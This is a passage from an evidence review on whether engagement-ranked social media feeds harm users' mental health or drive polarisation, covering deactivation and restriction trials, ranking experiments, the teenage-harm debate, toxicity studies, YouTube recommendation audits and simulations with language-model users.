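Like most research on wellbeing, their study concerns the effect of having social media at all. Other researchers have varied how much time people spend on it, and a few have varied the ranking. Only experiments on the ranking can directly test whether the ranking itself is harmful, but the other studies show how much harm social media might do overall, some or all of which could come from the ranking.

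### Having social media at all

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If mental health worsened by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) at colleges that had just gained Facebook, and by 0.02 SD over the same months at colleges without it, the estimated effect would be 0.08 SD. Permanent differences between colleges cancel out, as do events that affect all students alike.

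Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to an extra 2 per cent of students suffering from depression, on top of the 25 per cent who already did. This is about a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job. The damage was greatest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at high risk of mental illness. More of these students were diagnosed with depression, and more took antidepressants. The effect grew over the two and a half years that the data cover.

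Facebook seems to have done this by making it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The effect was larger among poorer students, those living off campus and those outside fraternities and sororities, who might have felt they were missing out. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' other drug use, which fits what people were posting at the time.

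Student mental health may have been changing differently at colleges that got Facebook early, for reasons unrelated to Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues accounted for steady differences in trend between colleges, and also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. The result held up, but these methods can't rule out every other explanation.

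The study is weak evidence for the comparison with leaded petrol, because Facebook had no ranked feed at the time. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), points out that the service had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content, although the US Surgeon General's advisory on social media and young people cited the study. If the estimate is right, a social network can harm people just by showing them one another's lives. Engagement ranking may have added to the harm since then, but it can't have caused the harm that Braghieri and colleagues measured.

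Deactivation experiments test more recent versions of these platforms. In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 or less to give it up for a month. The participants they paid to deactivate their accounts reported wellbeing about 0.09 standard deviations higher than the others.

Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow then joined a much larger experiment, part of the research academics carried out with Meta before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for the first week only. Both groups therefore deactivated for a time, which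 made people less likely to report feeling better just because they were in the group that had quit.

Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks. An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

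For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram brought a larger improvement, of 0.111 SD. This is the most suggestive figure in the study, since worries about Instagram have centred on young women. But the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the differences between the four age and sex groups fell just short of statistical significance. On Facebook, the benefit came mainly from people aged 35 and over, which few people had predicted.

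These effects are small compared with those of psychological interventions such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, which improved wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD in a review cited by Allcott and colleagues. Quitting also produced no statistically significant extra benefit for heavier users, who should have gained more than lighter users if the harm worked like that of cigarettes.

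However, participants did not give up social media. Those who left Instagram spent just as long on their phones, and those who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of the time they saved to other apps. Some of that time went to TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, which also rank posts by predicted engagement. The experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing one app with a mix of others, and could miss any harm the apps share.

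The people who took part may also be unusual. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who saw the invitation completed the study, and anyone who would not leave the platform for $25 a week was excluded. People who depend heavily on Instagram, whether it helps or harms them, might well have refused.

### Spending less time on it

Many other researchers have asked volunteers to cut down or stop for a while. Their trials are mostly small and last a few weeks, and reviewers who pool the results disagree about whether cutting down helps.

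The most favourable recent review is *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026. It pools 35 experiments in which researchers restricted people's social media use for at least 24 hours. The 7,160 participants were mostly of college age. The restrictions reduced symptoms of depression by about 0.22 standard deviations and anxiety by about 0.19, and raised wellbeing by about 0.36. Results varied a great deal between studies, and the average effect on wellbeing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.63.

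These effects are several times as large as those in the experiment with Meta, which had more than four times as many participants as all 35 studies combined. The review required a control group with no restriction. That rule is reasonable, but it would exclude the Meta experiment, the most precise evidence available, because people in its control group also deactivated their accounts for a week.

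There are two plausible reasons for the gap. Volunteers in small trials know whether they have cut down, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do, which would exaggerate the benefit. Some of those trials also restricted all social media, whereas the Meta participants could move to another app, so the Meta experiment may understate the benefit of using less social media overall.

The preprint also estimates that a worldwide reduction in use could prevent 17.5 per cent of cases of depressive symptoms. This is a bold extrapolation from a few weeks' abstinence among volunteers in their late teens and twenties. It assumes that everyone would benefit similarly and that people would not get used to the change.

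Other reviews have found weaker evidence of harm. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled experiments and found no significant effect on mental health. Critics objected that he had combined trials of cutting down with trials of stopping altogether, and had merged different outcomes into one. A separate review of abstinence trials, led by Laura Lemahieu of the University of Antwerp, found no improvement in mental health from taking a break, according to PsyPost. Some of the earlier trials had found that logging off improved people's mood, and others that it left them lonely.

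*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) included both kinds of restriction, in 32 articles covering 5,544 people. The average participant was 23, and every study used college students or other adults. Trials like these provide almost no direct evidence about teenagers, who are at the centre of the public argument.

The estimated effect can depend on which trials are counted. Allcott and colleagues counted only experiments in which people gave up social media completely for at least a week. They found seven before their own, with effects from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations and a weighted average of 0.11. The largest and smallest effects both came from trials with about 150 people, as one would expect if small samples were producing a lot of noise.

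A more basic problem with trials of time limits is that people ignore the limits. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four trials with participants who were using social media for nearly three hours a day at the start. Of the 346 people who had a 30-minute limit and provided later data, only 10 per cent kept to it for even one week. In a new trial, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of the people with that limit did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two met it every day. Wellbeing did not improve in any of the trials, but hardly anyone used social media much less, so the trials can't show whether using it less would have helped.

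### Changing only the ranking

Milli and colleagues' audit could not show whether the anger and sadness that Twitter's algorithm provoked would last. Two of the experiments on polarisation also measured wellbeing over a longer period.

Gauthier and colleagues asked X users how satisfied they were with their lives before and after seven weeks on an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, and measured wellbeing with a World Health Organization scale. People use it to rate how often in the past two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days have been filled with things that interest them. Neither team found a significant effect. In the table, a negative number means lower wellbeing, and the ranges for X are derived from the reported significance levels.

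| Change to the ranking | Effect on wellbeing (SD) | Plausible range (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm switched on | −0.033 | −0.10 to +0.04 |
| X's algorithm switched off | −0.010 | −0.05 to +0.03 |
| Five alternative rankings, pooled | −0.003 | −0.04 to +0.03 |

These results make it unlikely that using a differently ranked feed for a few months would greatly change the average adult's mood, but they do not rule out an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook. If switching on X's algorithm had reduced wellbeing by 0.06 SD, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

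Ranking should have a much smaller effect than leaving Facebook. The chronological feed of 2020 reduced time on Facebook by 20 per cent. If leaving Facebook improves people's emotional state by 0.060 SD, and the benefit is proportional to the time saved, that reduction would improve it by only 0.012 SD. A simple trial would need about 100,000 people in each group to detect such a small difference reliably. Ranking could also affect people through the posts it selects, which might make the effect larger, but nothing in the two experiments suggests that it did.

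The alternative rankings are also a weak test of whether ranking for engagement harms wellbeing, because they kept most of the posts each platform had selected and aimed mainly to reduce political hostility. Moving posts about dieting or other people's holidays further down the feed might do more for wellbeing, since Braghieri and colleagues found signs that social comparison was the problem.

Neither experiment shows how feeds affect teenagers. The participants in the X experiment were about 50 years old on average, and Stray and colleagues recruited only adults. A better test would give some teenagers a feed ranked for engagement and others a feed ranked for a different objective, on the same app and with the same friends. It would also need to last long enough for habits and moods to change.

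### The dispute over teenagers

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, his colleague Zach Rausch and the psychologist Jean Twenge have argued that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in US teenagers' mental health since about 2012. The decline is substantial. Braghieri and colleagues cite an 83 per cent rise between 2008 and 2018 in the number of people aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year. Distress among people aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, on a standard measure that Allcott and colleagues use for comparison.

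Haidt and Twenge emphasise that teenagers adopted smartphones and social media at about the time their mental health began to deteriorate. The timing is suggestive, but many other things changed in those years, which is also the weakness of the matching curves for lead and crime. Nor is the match exact, since teenage suicides began to rise around 2008, about four years before the date that supporters usually give. Haidt himself also blames the loss of unsupervised play and overprotective parents, and other researchers have found that economic conditions affect teenagers' mental health.

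They also argue that an average across all teenagers could understate the harm to girls. Haidt and Rausch (2024) write in *An Overview of Social Media Experiments on Anxiety, Depression, and Well-Being* that few people dispute the correlation between social media use and depression or anxiety, especially among girls and heavy users. The result for young women who left Instagram fits this argument, although those women were adults and the analysis was exploratory.

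Their critics include the psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Ferguson. The best-known figure on this side comes from Orben and Przybylski's 2019 analysis of large surveys, in which digital technology use explained less than 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. The association was about as strong as the one between wellbeing and wearing glasses or eating potatoes.

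Explaining 0.4 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, the square root of 0.004. A teenager whose use is one SD above average would therefore score about 0.06 SD lower on wellbeing. This small difference could easily come from something else, such as a troubled home. But a low percentage does not by itself show that an exposure is harmless. On the curve that Lanphear and colleagues estimated for lead, a child whose blood lead is 1.8 times the typical level loses about 1.6 IQ points. If blood lead in a town typically varied by that much, lead would explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in IQ there, but that would not be a reason to keep leaded petrol.

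The comparison with potatoes is effective because nobody thinks that potatoes make teenagers miserable. If potatoes have a correlation of the same size, then correlations of this size can arise without any harm. Researchers believe the association between lead and IQ because they also have a mechanism and animal experiments. Supporters of Haidt and Twenge need similar evidence from outside the surveys.

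Odgers and other critics also argue that causation may run the other way, since already depressed teenagers may turn to social media for company or distraction. Researchers can partly test this by questioning the same teenagers repeatedly and checking which change came first. The results are mixed and often small, and depend on how researchers analyse the data. The clearest associations are with use that teenagers struggle to control and with bad experiences online, such as bullying, rather than with hours of use. Those associations are also hard to interpret, because questionnaires about out-of-control use partly measure distress.

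Allcott and colleagues used the Meta experiment to check what they would have concluded from ordinary surveys of the same people instead of the randomised comparison. Comparing heavier with lighter users gave misleading answers, and so did following individuals over time. The errors went in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. The participants were adults, but there is no obvious reason why surveys of teenagers should be more reliable. The small correlations in surveys, and the larger ones among girls, are therefore poor evidence of whether social media is safe or dangerous.

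Effects on groups are the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Haidt, Rausch and Twenge argue that social media changed teenage life even for those who do not use it. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, builds on this argument to object to using trials of quitting social media as evidence against their hypothesis. Felton defends the hypothesis only against this criticism and does not endorse it in full.

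Felton argues that the trials don't test what concerns Haidt and Twenge, which is the effect of nearly all teenagers joining social media and staying for years. The trials usually measure what happens when one adult leaves for a few weeks while everyone else stays. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep doing so after three weeks away, and a girl who joins for the first time may pick up the habit quickly. If so, quitting would undo only part of the harm done by joining.

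Other people's use can also affect someone who abstains. Friends may show posts to her on their own phones, or become depressed and lower her mood too. She may miss invitations because everyone makes plans on the app. Schools and clubs may start to assume that every pupil has an account. In the last two cases, a trial could find that quitting makes a teenager lonelier, although she would be happier if all her friends quit too.

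This is a good reason not to treat small effects in individual trials as proof that the total effect is small, but it isn't evidence that the total effect is large. The study of colleges captured some of these group effects, since Facebook reached a whole campus at once. Its estimate of 0.085 SD is only about 40 per cent larger than the effect of one person leaving Facebook in 2020. The comparison is rough because the two figures concern different people and very different versions of Facebook. Still, the best evidence from whole communities so far doesn't suggest that individual trials miss most of the harm.

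Felton recommends trials that randomise whole groups, such as schools, instead of individuals. If every pupil in 50 schools stayed off social media for a year while 50 similar schools carried on as usual, the comparison would include the effects of lost invitations and changed friendships. It would not measure the influence of the wider culture, and pupils might not comply. Even if pupils clearly benefited, the trial would not show whether ranking posts differently could have achieved the same thing.

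### Whether the parallel with nicotine holds

Nicotine makes it hard for smokers to stop even when they want to, and people who compare feeds with cigarettes often say that feeds are addictive too. Shane Tews disputes this in *Social Media Addiction Lawsuits* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Tews notes that social media addiction is not an official psychiatric diagnosis and has no agreed list of symptoms. The American manual of mental disorders recognises only one behavioural addiction, to gambling.

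Social media addiction is not an official diagnosis, but this is weaker evidence against its existence than it may seem. The DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, has classed gambling disorder as an addiction only since 2013, though people were addicted to gambling before then. Without agreed criteria, however, estimates of how many people are addicted to social media depend on which questionnaire researchers choose. A lawyer or journalist who calls a feed addictive might mean that it causes a clinical condition, or only that people find it hard to put down.

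Tews also quotes a study that separates addiction from habit. A habit is something people do automatically in a familiar situation, such as opening Instagram whenever they wait for a bus. An addict craves the thing and keeps using it despite serious damage to health, work or relationships. Heavy users of social media may have a strong habit without being addicted. According to the study, calling frequent use an addiction probably makes it harder for people to understand how to control it. Someone with a habit can change the situation that triggers it, for instance by moving the app off the home screen, but may not try if they believe they are addicted.

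People do seem to use social media more than they want to, whether or not that counts as addiction. Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, which Braghieri and colleagues cite as evidence of digital addiction. They paid some people to reduce their use for a few weeks, and gave some an app that let them limit their own future screen time. Those who were paid continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that using it is partly a habit. Those given the app also cut their use substantially. People with perfect self-control would have no reason to set such limits, because they could cut back without them.

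From these results and a mathematical model of habit, the three economists estimated that problems of self-control cause 31 per cent of social media use. This is the best evidence that feeds create an internality, a harm to users' later selves. For someone who spends two hours a day on social media, that would be about 37 minutes they would rather have spent on something else. They would be content with the other 83 minutes, or at least would not have wanted to prevent them.

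The figure doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking, since people also lack self-control with television and biscuits. But chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, so ranking probably accounts for some of the excess use. People may have valued some of the time they gave up, because a chronological feed can also be less interesting.

Experiments in cutting down give mixed evidence of dependence. The young adults who ignored their half-hour limits look a little like smokers who can't quit, though they may not have cared much about limits that researchers had set for them. In the Meta experiment, only 15 to 20 per cent of the people with $150 at stake used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90 per cent of the control group. The paid group had already said they would leave for that rate, and they could still use other apps, so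 they were not the users who would find it hardest to stop. Still, most of them stayed away for six weeks for $25 a week, which is hard to reconcile with the typical user being as dependent on the platform as smokers are on nicotine.

Social media also has benefits that cigarettes lack. Tews cites a 2024 report by the US National Academies that describes social media use as a shifting mixture of "the risky, the beneficial, and the mundane". People who leave Instagram may lose touch with friends, whereas smokers lose little of lasting value by quitting. When people feel worse after logging off, they may be missing their friends rather than going through withdrawal.

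Nicotine dependence keeps people smoking, but the smoke does most of the damage. A feed could similarly keep people scrolling without harming them much, if what they see is harmless. Posts about self-starvation could also seriously harm a girl who isn't addicted to the app. Showing that feeds are habit-forming would therefore support only part of the tobacco comparison, which also requires evidence that the extra use harms people.

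### How a small average can hide serious harm

Most of the results above are averages, which can hide serious harm to a minority. A feed could lower the mood of 5 per cent of its users by a full SD, enough to turn an ordinary teenager into an unusually unhappy one, and have no effect on the rest. The average effect would then be only 0.05 SD, roughly what the experiments found for Facebook and Instagram. If another 10 per cent of users gained half an SD, perhaps because they found friends they could not find at school, the average would be zero, even though a platform with 20 million teenage users would still be seriously harming a million of them.

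Some studies show signs of such differences. The damage from Facebook's arrival at colleges was greatest among students already at risk of mental illness. In the 2018 deactivation experiment, people who were unhappier to begin with benefited more from leaving. But the much larger experiment in 2020 found no significant difference of this kind. *Reducing social media use decreases loneliness regardless of gender* (2026) describes a trial in which young people with anxiety and depression became less lonely when their social media use was restricted. The benefit did not depend on their sex or on how much they compared themselves with others, so social comparison may not explain it.

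People can also use the possibility of hidden harm to dismiss every null result. Researchers who test enough subgroups will nearly always find one that seems to have suffered. If a feed affected no one and a team tested 20 separate groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, it should expect about one false positive. Researchers can guard against this by naming the vulnerable groups before they collect data. Girls aged 11 to 13 and teenagers with a history of depression would be obvious choices, and a trial should recruit enough of them to give a clear answer.

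If nobody knows who is vulnerable, researchers can look at the spread of the results as well as the average. In the example where 5 per cent of users lose a full SD and nobody gains, the SD of the whole group would rise by only about 2 per cent, and a trial would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have a reasonable chance of detecting this. Researchers could also switch the same person's ranking on and off several times and record their mood daily. A teenager whose mood fell every time the ranking came back on would probably be reacting to it, though a single bad fortnight could be a coincidence.

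Trials need many more participants to detect effects on rare and severe outcomes. If one teenager in 1,000 goes to hospital for self-harm each year, and engagement ranking increases that risk by a fifth, a one-year trial with 5,000 teenagers in each group would have about five cases without the ranking and six with it. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. To detect the increase in risk reliably, researchers would need more than 400,000 teenagers in each group and access to their hospital records.

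No university could recruit enough volunteers for a trial of that size, but a large platform could run one. Facebook has already tested an experimental ranking on a random group of users for two years to see how it affected their activity. A similar test could give some teenagers a less engaging ranking and, with their families' consent, link the results to health records to measure self-harm as well as time spent on the app.

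## Whether the harm comes from the content or from the ranking

A trial that linked ranking to health records would compare two ways of ordering the same posts. Many critics of the comparison with lead and tobacco think the harm comes from something other than the order. Some point to the posts themselves, and others to the people who seek them out, the way online networks form, or changes in society that have little to do with feeds.

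### A feed of drying paint

After two juries found against Meta in March 2026, Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations matter only because of the content they deliver. He imagines an Instagram that keeps all these features but shows only videos of paint drying, and says it would addict and harm nobody. The law professor Eric Goldman similarly calls the legal line between design and content "illusory".

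Masnick's earlier article for Techdirt made the related point that tobacco smoke and lead damage the body directly, whereas the body does not metabolise speech. Masnick accepts that words can frighten people or affect them badly in other ways, so the argument is about how the harm happens, not whether it can. It does identify a real difference from lead, because a given dose of lead is bad for any child, while a post about dieting may bore one reader and badly hurt another.

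The paint-drying example shows that a feed needs harmful or at least absorbing content to do harm. It doesn't show that the ranking makes no difference. A simple model helps to separate the two:

harm = sum over posts of (exposure × harm per exposure)

The total harm from a post is its exposure, meaning the number of times people see it, multiplied by the average harm per exposure. Ranking changes exposure, and the post's content largely determines the harm per exposure. On Masnick's imaginary Instagram, harm per exposure is zero for every post, so the total is zero however the app ranks them. But even the most harmful video adds nothing to the total if nobody watches it.

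Suppose a post does one unit of harm per viewing, and ranking raises its viewings from 1,000 to 5,000. All 5,000 units of harm depend on the post, and 4,000 of them also depend on the ranking, so the two shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Masnick is therefore right that the content is necessary, but a platform could prevent four-fifths of the harm by not boosting the post, without deleting it.

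The model weakens the comparison with leaded petrol, because an engagement objective does harm only if there is harmful content to promote, whereas tetraethyl lead was poisonous by itself. Ranking can also reduce exposure to harmful content. Reason's *In Defense of Algorithms* quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, predicting that people would see more hate speech and misinformation without the algorithm, because it also demotes bad posts. Meta's 2020 experiment supports his prediction for untrustworthy sources but not for uncivil posts.

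### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Researchers can study harm per exposure by leaving a platform's ranking alone and removing certain posts after it has selected them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube who installed a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded their activity. It then began hiding toxic text from a random group without telling them. It hid any text that software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion.

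Over six weeks, the extension hid 7 per cent of posts, comments and replies, which lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 per cent. People then used the platforms a little less. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9 per cent. People spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The posts and comments they wrote also became less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own writing.

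In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Yet there were signs that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Someone can dislike a post and still be unable to resist reading the replies. A system that ranks posts by predicted engagement would count those clicks in the post's favour, so toxic content and engagement ranking are not really rival explanations of the harm.

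*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts for six weeks raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding an equal number of posts at random had no such effect, so disruption to the feed did not cause the rise.

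Of the possible explanations the researchers measured, loneliness increased the most, by 0.34 standard deviations. They suggest that toxic posts often come from friends and political allies, and that people who can't see these posts lose touch with what their circle is arguing about. In support of this, the damage was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised by topic.

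If this result is correct, ranking doesn't make readers anxious or depressed by showing them more rude posts. That is a problem both for those who blame the content and for those who blame the ranking. But the effect is more than twice as large as the benefit of leaving Facebook altogether, and the study was far smaller, so it needs repeating. Stray and colleagues, whose study included a ranking that moved insults down the feed, detected no overall effect on wellbeing.

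Toxicity in this sense also leaves out much of what parents worry about, because a video that praises starvation can be polite. And a post can harm people who never read it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note strong evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes, so hiding such posts could protect the people they target even if it made some readers lonelier.

### People who go looking for extreme material

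Some critics of the comparison accept that certain posts are harmful, but say that people find them because they want them. In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Munger and Phillips (2022) explain this in terms of supply and demand. YouTube made political video very cheap to produce, since one person with a webcam can make an hour of it in an hour and live on donations from a small but devoted audience. Demand may already have existed among people who were isolated, out of work or hostile to the mainstream media, but had never had a channel that matched their views. Recommendations helped connect these viewers with such channels. Munger and Phillips think the greater danger is the communities that form around the channels.

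Munger and Phillips also found that viewing of far-right videos peaked in 2017, so YouTube's January 2019 change to its algorithm, which demoted them, can't have started the decline. The timing is weaker evidence about what caused the earlier rise, because the algorithm is secret and its recommendations could have contributed. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Reason, they called it "wishful thinking" to suppose that Google could make these channels much less powerful by changing the algorithm.

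Exposure to such material is also very uneven. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence, mostly from the United States and Western Europe. Around the 2016 American election, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. In the second half of 2020, 6.3 per cent of YouTube users accounted for about 80 per cent of exposure to extremist channels, and only 0.4 per cent of the site's recommendations led to those channels. One of the reviewers, the economist David Rothschild, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people who come to YouTube for baking videos to end up on Nazi websites.

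Other researchers dispute this reassuring picture. Scientific American describes a vigorous academic debate about the extent of misinformation, and cites a commentary in *Nature* that called misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Budak and colleagues themselves want platforms to answer for the small groups that see the most false and extremist content, where they think the risk of real harm is greatest. They expect people to see more of this content in countries where platforms moderate less.

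Those groups may receive far more such recommendations than other people, which an average of 0.4 per cent doesn't show. But concentrated exposure fits the petrol comparison badly. If 1 per cent of users receive most of the exposure, extremist material is more like alcohol or cigarettes, which do much of their damage to heavy users. Ordinary political hostility is more widespread, so the petrol comparison may suit it better.

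An ingenious test of demand is *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023). The study used real Americans' YouTube histories from a panel that records desktop browsing. In each run, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos that one of these people had watched, so that YouTube had the same evidence of each account's tastes. One account then kept copying the person for another 60 videos. The other three followed the recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.

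The researchers did this for 125 people, chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right videos. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people they had been copying. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another test, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right material disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 videos, but a little still appeared on the homepage after 90.

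The experiment is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing these viewers further than they were already going. It is weaker evidence about what they would have watched without recommendations, because they had been using the ordinary site with recommendations on. If YouTube offers someone ten videos, one of them extreme, and the person always picks that one, their history will be more extreme than the average recommendation, even though YouTube recommended every video in it. The results also apply only to desktop viewing after the 2019 changes.

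Other audits of YouTube have reached more worrying conclusions. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on the site's recommendations, found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommendation system. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, researchers trained automated accounts on videos of different political leanings. The longer the accounts furthest to the right followed recommendations, the more far-right recommendations they received. They also received more recommendations of problematic channels than the other accounts did. But the accounts clicked on whatever came next, and the researchers had no data on what real users would have done. The findings are compatible with Hosseinmardi's, since a far-right viewer's recommendations can be more extreme than other people's but milder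 than what that viewer chooses.

The experiment with news lists by D'Ignazi and colleagues showed that demand also depends partly on what people see first. All ten articles in a list were about the same event, and readers were randomly assigned a ranking, so differences in taste or supply can't explain why left-wing and right-wing readers clicked more on extreme articles when the list was ranked by engagement. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly, which suggests that the ranking strengthened leanings people already had.

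*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India. People shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they viewed fewer posts rather than because they became less likely to choose toxic ones to share. Their tastes seem to have changed less than their exposure did, so both sides can claim some support from the result.

### A simulated platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, argue that the root of the trouble is how follower networks grow, rather than how posts are ranked. They simulated a small platform with 500 users, each played by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They gave each user a persona based on a real respondent to an American election survey, with an age, income, religion, party and interests.

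The simulation ran for 10,000 steps. At each step, the program picked a user at random and showed the model that user's profile and either some news headlines or a feed of ten posts. The model then decided whether the user would write a post about one of the headlines, repost something or follow another user. Reposting shows a post to the user's own followers, who may then follow its author. Emotional and partisan reactions can therefore determine who gains an audience, even if the platform isn't designed to reward them.

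Three familiar problems appeared. About 92 per cent of follows were between users on the same political side. The top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower counts.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. But the basic version used a simple form of engagement ranking, since five of the ten posts in each feed came from strangers and had already attracted many reposts. A second version, in which the strangers' posts appeared newest first, is the better test.

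| Outcome | With much-reposted posts | With newest posts |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
| Reposts of the most popular post | 243 | 57 |
| Inequality of followers (0 = equal, 1 = one user has them all) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Political segregation | High | No lower |
| Link between partisanship and influence | Weak | Stronger |

Removing the engagement ranking greatly reduced the concentration of attention but did not reduce segregation, and it made partisan users relatively more influential. The result supports the network objection for segregation but contradicts it for concentration. None of the measures covers how users felt about their opponents or themselves. Segregation may also do less harm than people assume, since Nyhan and colleagues detected no change in real Facebook users' attitudes when they reduced like-minded posts.

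It is also unclear how closely simulated users behave like people. Language models learn from human writing, including much about how partisans behave online. A model playing a Republican may therefore imitate the Republicans in its training data, whose habits formed on platforms that ranked by engagement. Those habits would remain in the model even if the simulation had no ranking. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other language models, but those could share the same bias. They present their findings as a starting point for further research.

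There is some evidence that such simulations can predict simple behaviour. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a team that included Meta researchers showed real posts from X to 13,835 simulated users. Adding verified news to their feeds made them engage with news more, as in a comparable experiment on people. Moving news to a prominent position had a larger effect than adding more of it, which suggests that simulated users, like real ones, respond strongly to the order of a feed. However, predicting whether people will click on a news story is much easier than predicting whom they will follow over several years.

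### Older Americans and other countries

If feeds were the main cause of polarisation, it should have risen fastest among the people who use them most, and in every country where they are popular. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro have found neither pattern. In 2017 they found that polarisation had grown most among the oldest Americans, who were least likely to use the internet or social media. *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* reports that, compared with earlier Republican candidates, Donald Trump did best among the groups that were least active online.

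Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, measured how feelings towards political parties changed in twelve wealthy countries over four decades. Polarisation rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six. In an earlier version covering nine countries, it fell in Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany (Mountain View Voice, 2020), where people also use Facebook and YouTube. Boxell and colleagues wrote in that version that the pattern best fits causes more distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news, growing racial divisions and changes in who supports each party.

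The age pattern is strong evidence against a large direct effect, because young people should have polarised fastest if reading a ranked feed were the main cause. It is weaker evidence against indirect effects, such as those reaching older people through television. But these indirect effects would have to be larger than the direct effect on the young, and nobody has shown that they are.

The international comparison has a different weakness, because engagement ranking existed for only the last part of the four decades. If the gap between a country's parties narrowed by six degrees before ranked feeds arrived and then widened by three, polarisation would have fallen over the whole period even if feeds had caused all of the later increase. A more informative test would be whether each country's trend changed direction after the large platforms adopted ranking. The comparison is most damaging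 to the claim that feeds explain most of America's long rise in polarisation, but it does not prove that they contributed nothing. As with lead and crime, the failure of the pattern abroad could also mean that the effect depends on local conditions.

Other research does link digital media to polarisation. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most causal studies associated social media or internet use with greater polarisation in established democracies, although results varied between countries. In one exception, two months of news from outlets with opposing political views on Facebook reduced affective polarisation. Most of this evidence concerns social media or internet use in general, so it can't show how much of any increase is due to ranking.

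### What switching off the ranking leaves in place

Experiments that reorder a feed isolate the ranking's effect on what people see, but they don't measure its effect on what people write, which could also matter.

| Feed | Hostile posts per 100 |
|---|---|
| Ranked feed today | 16 |
| Chronological feed today | 10 |
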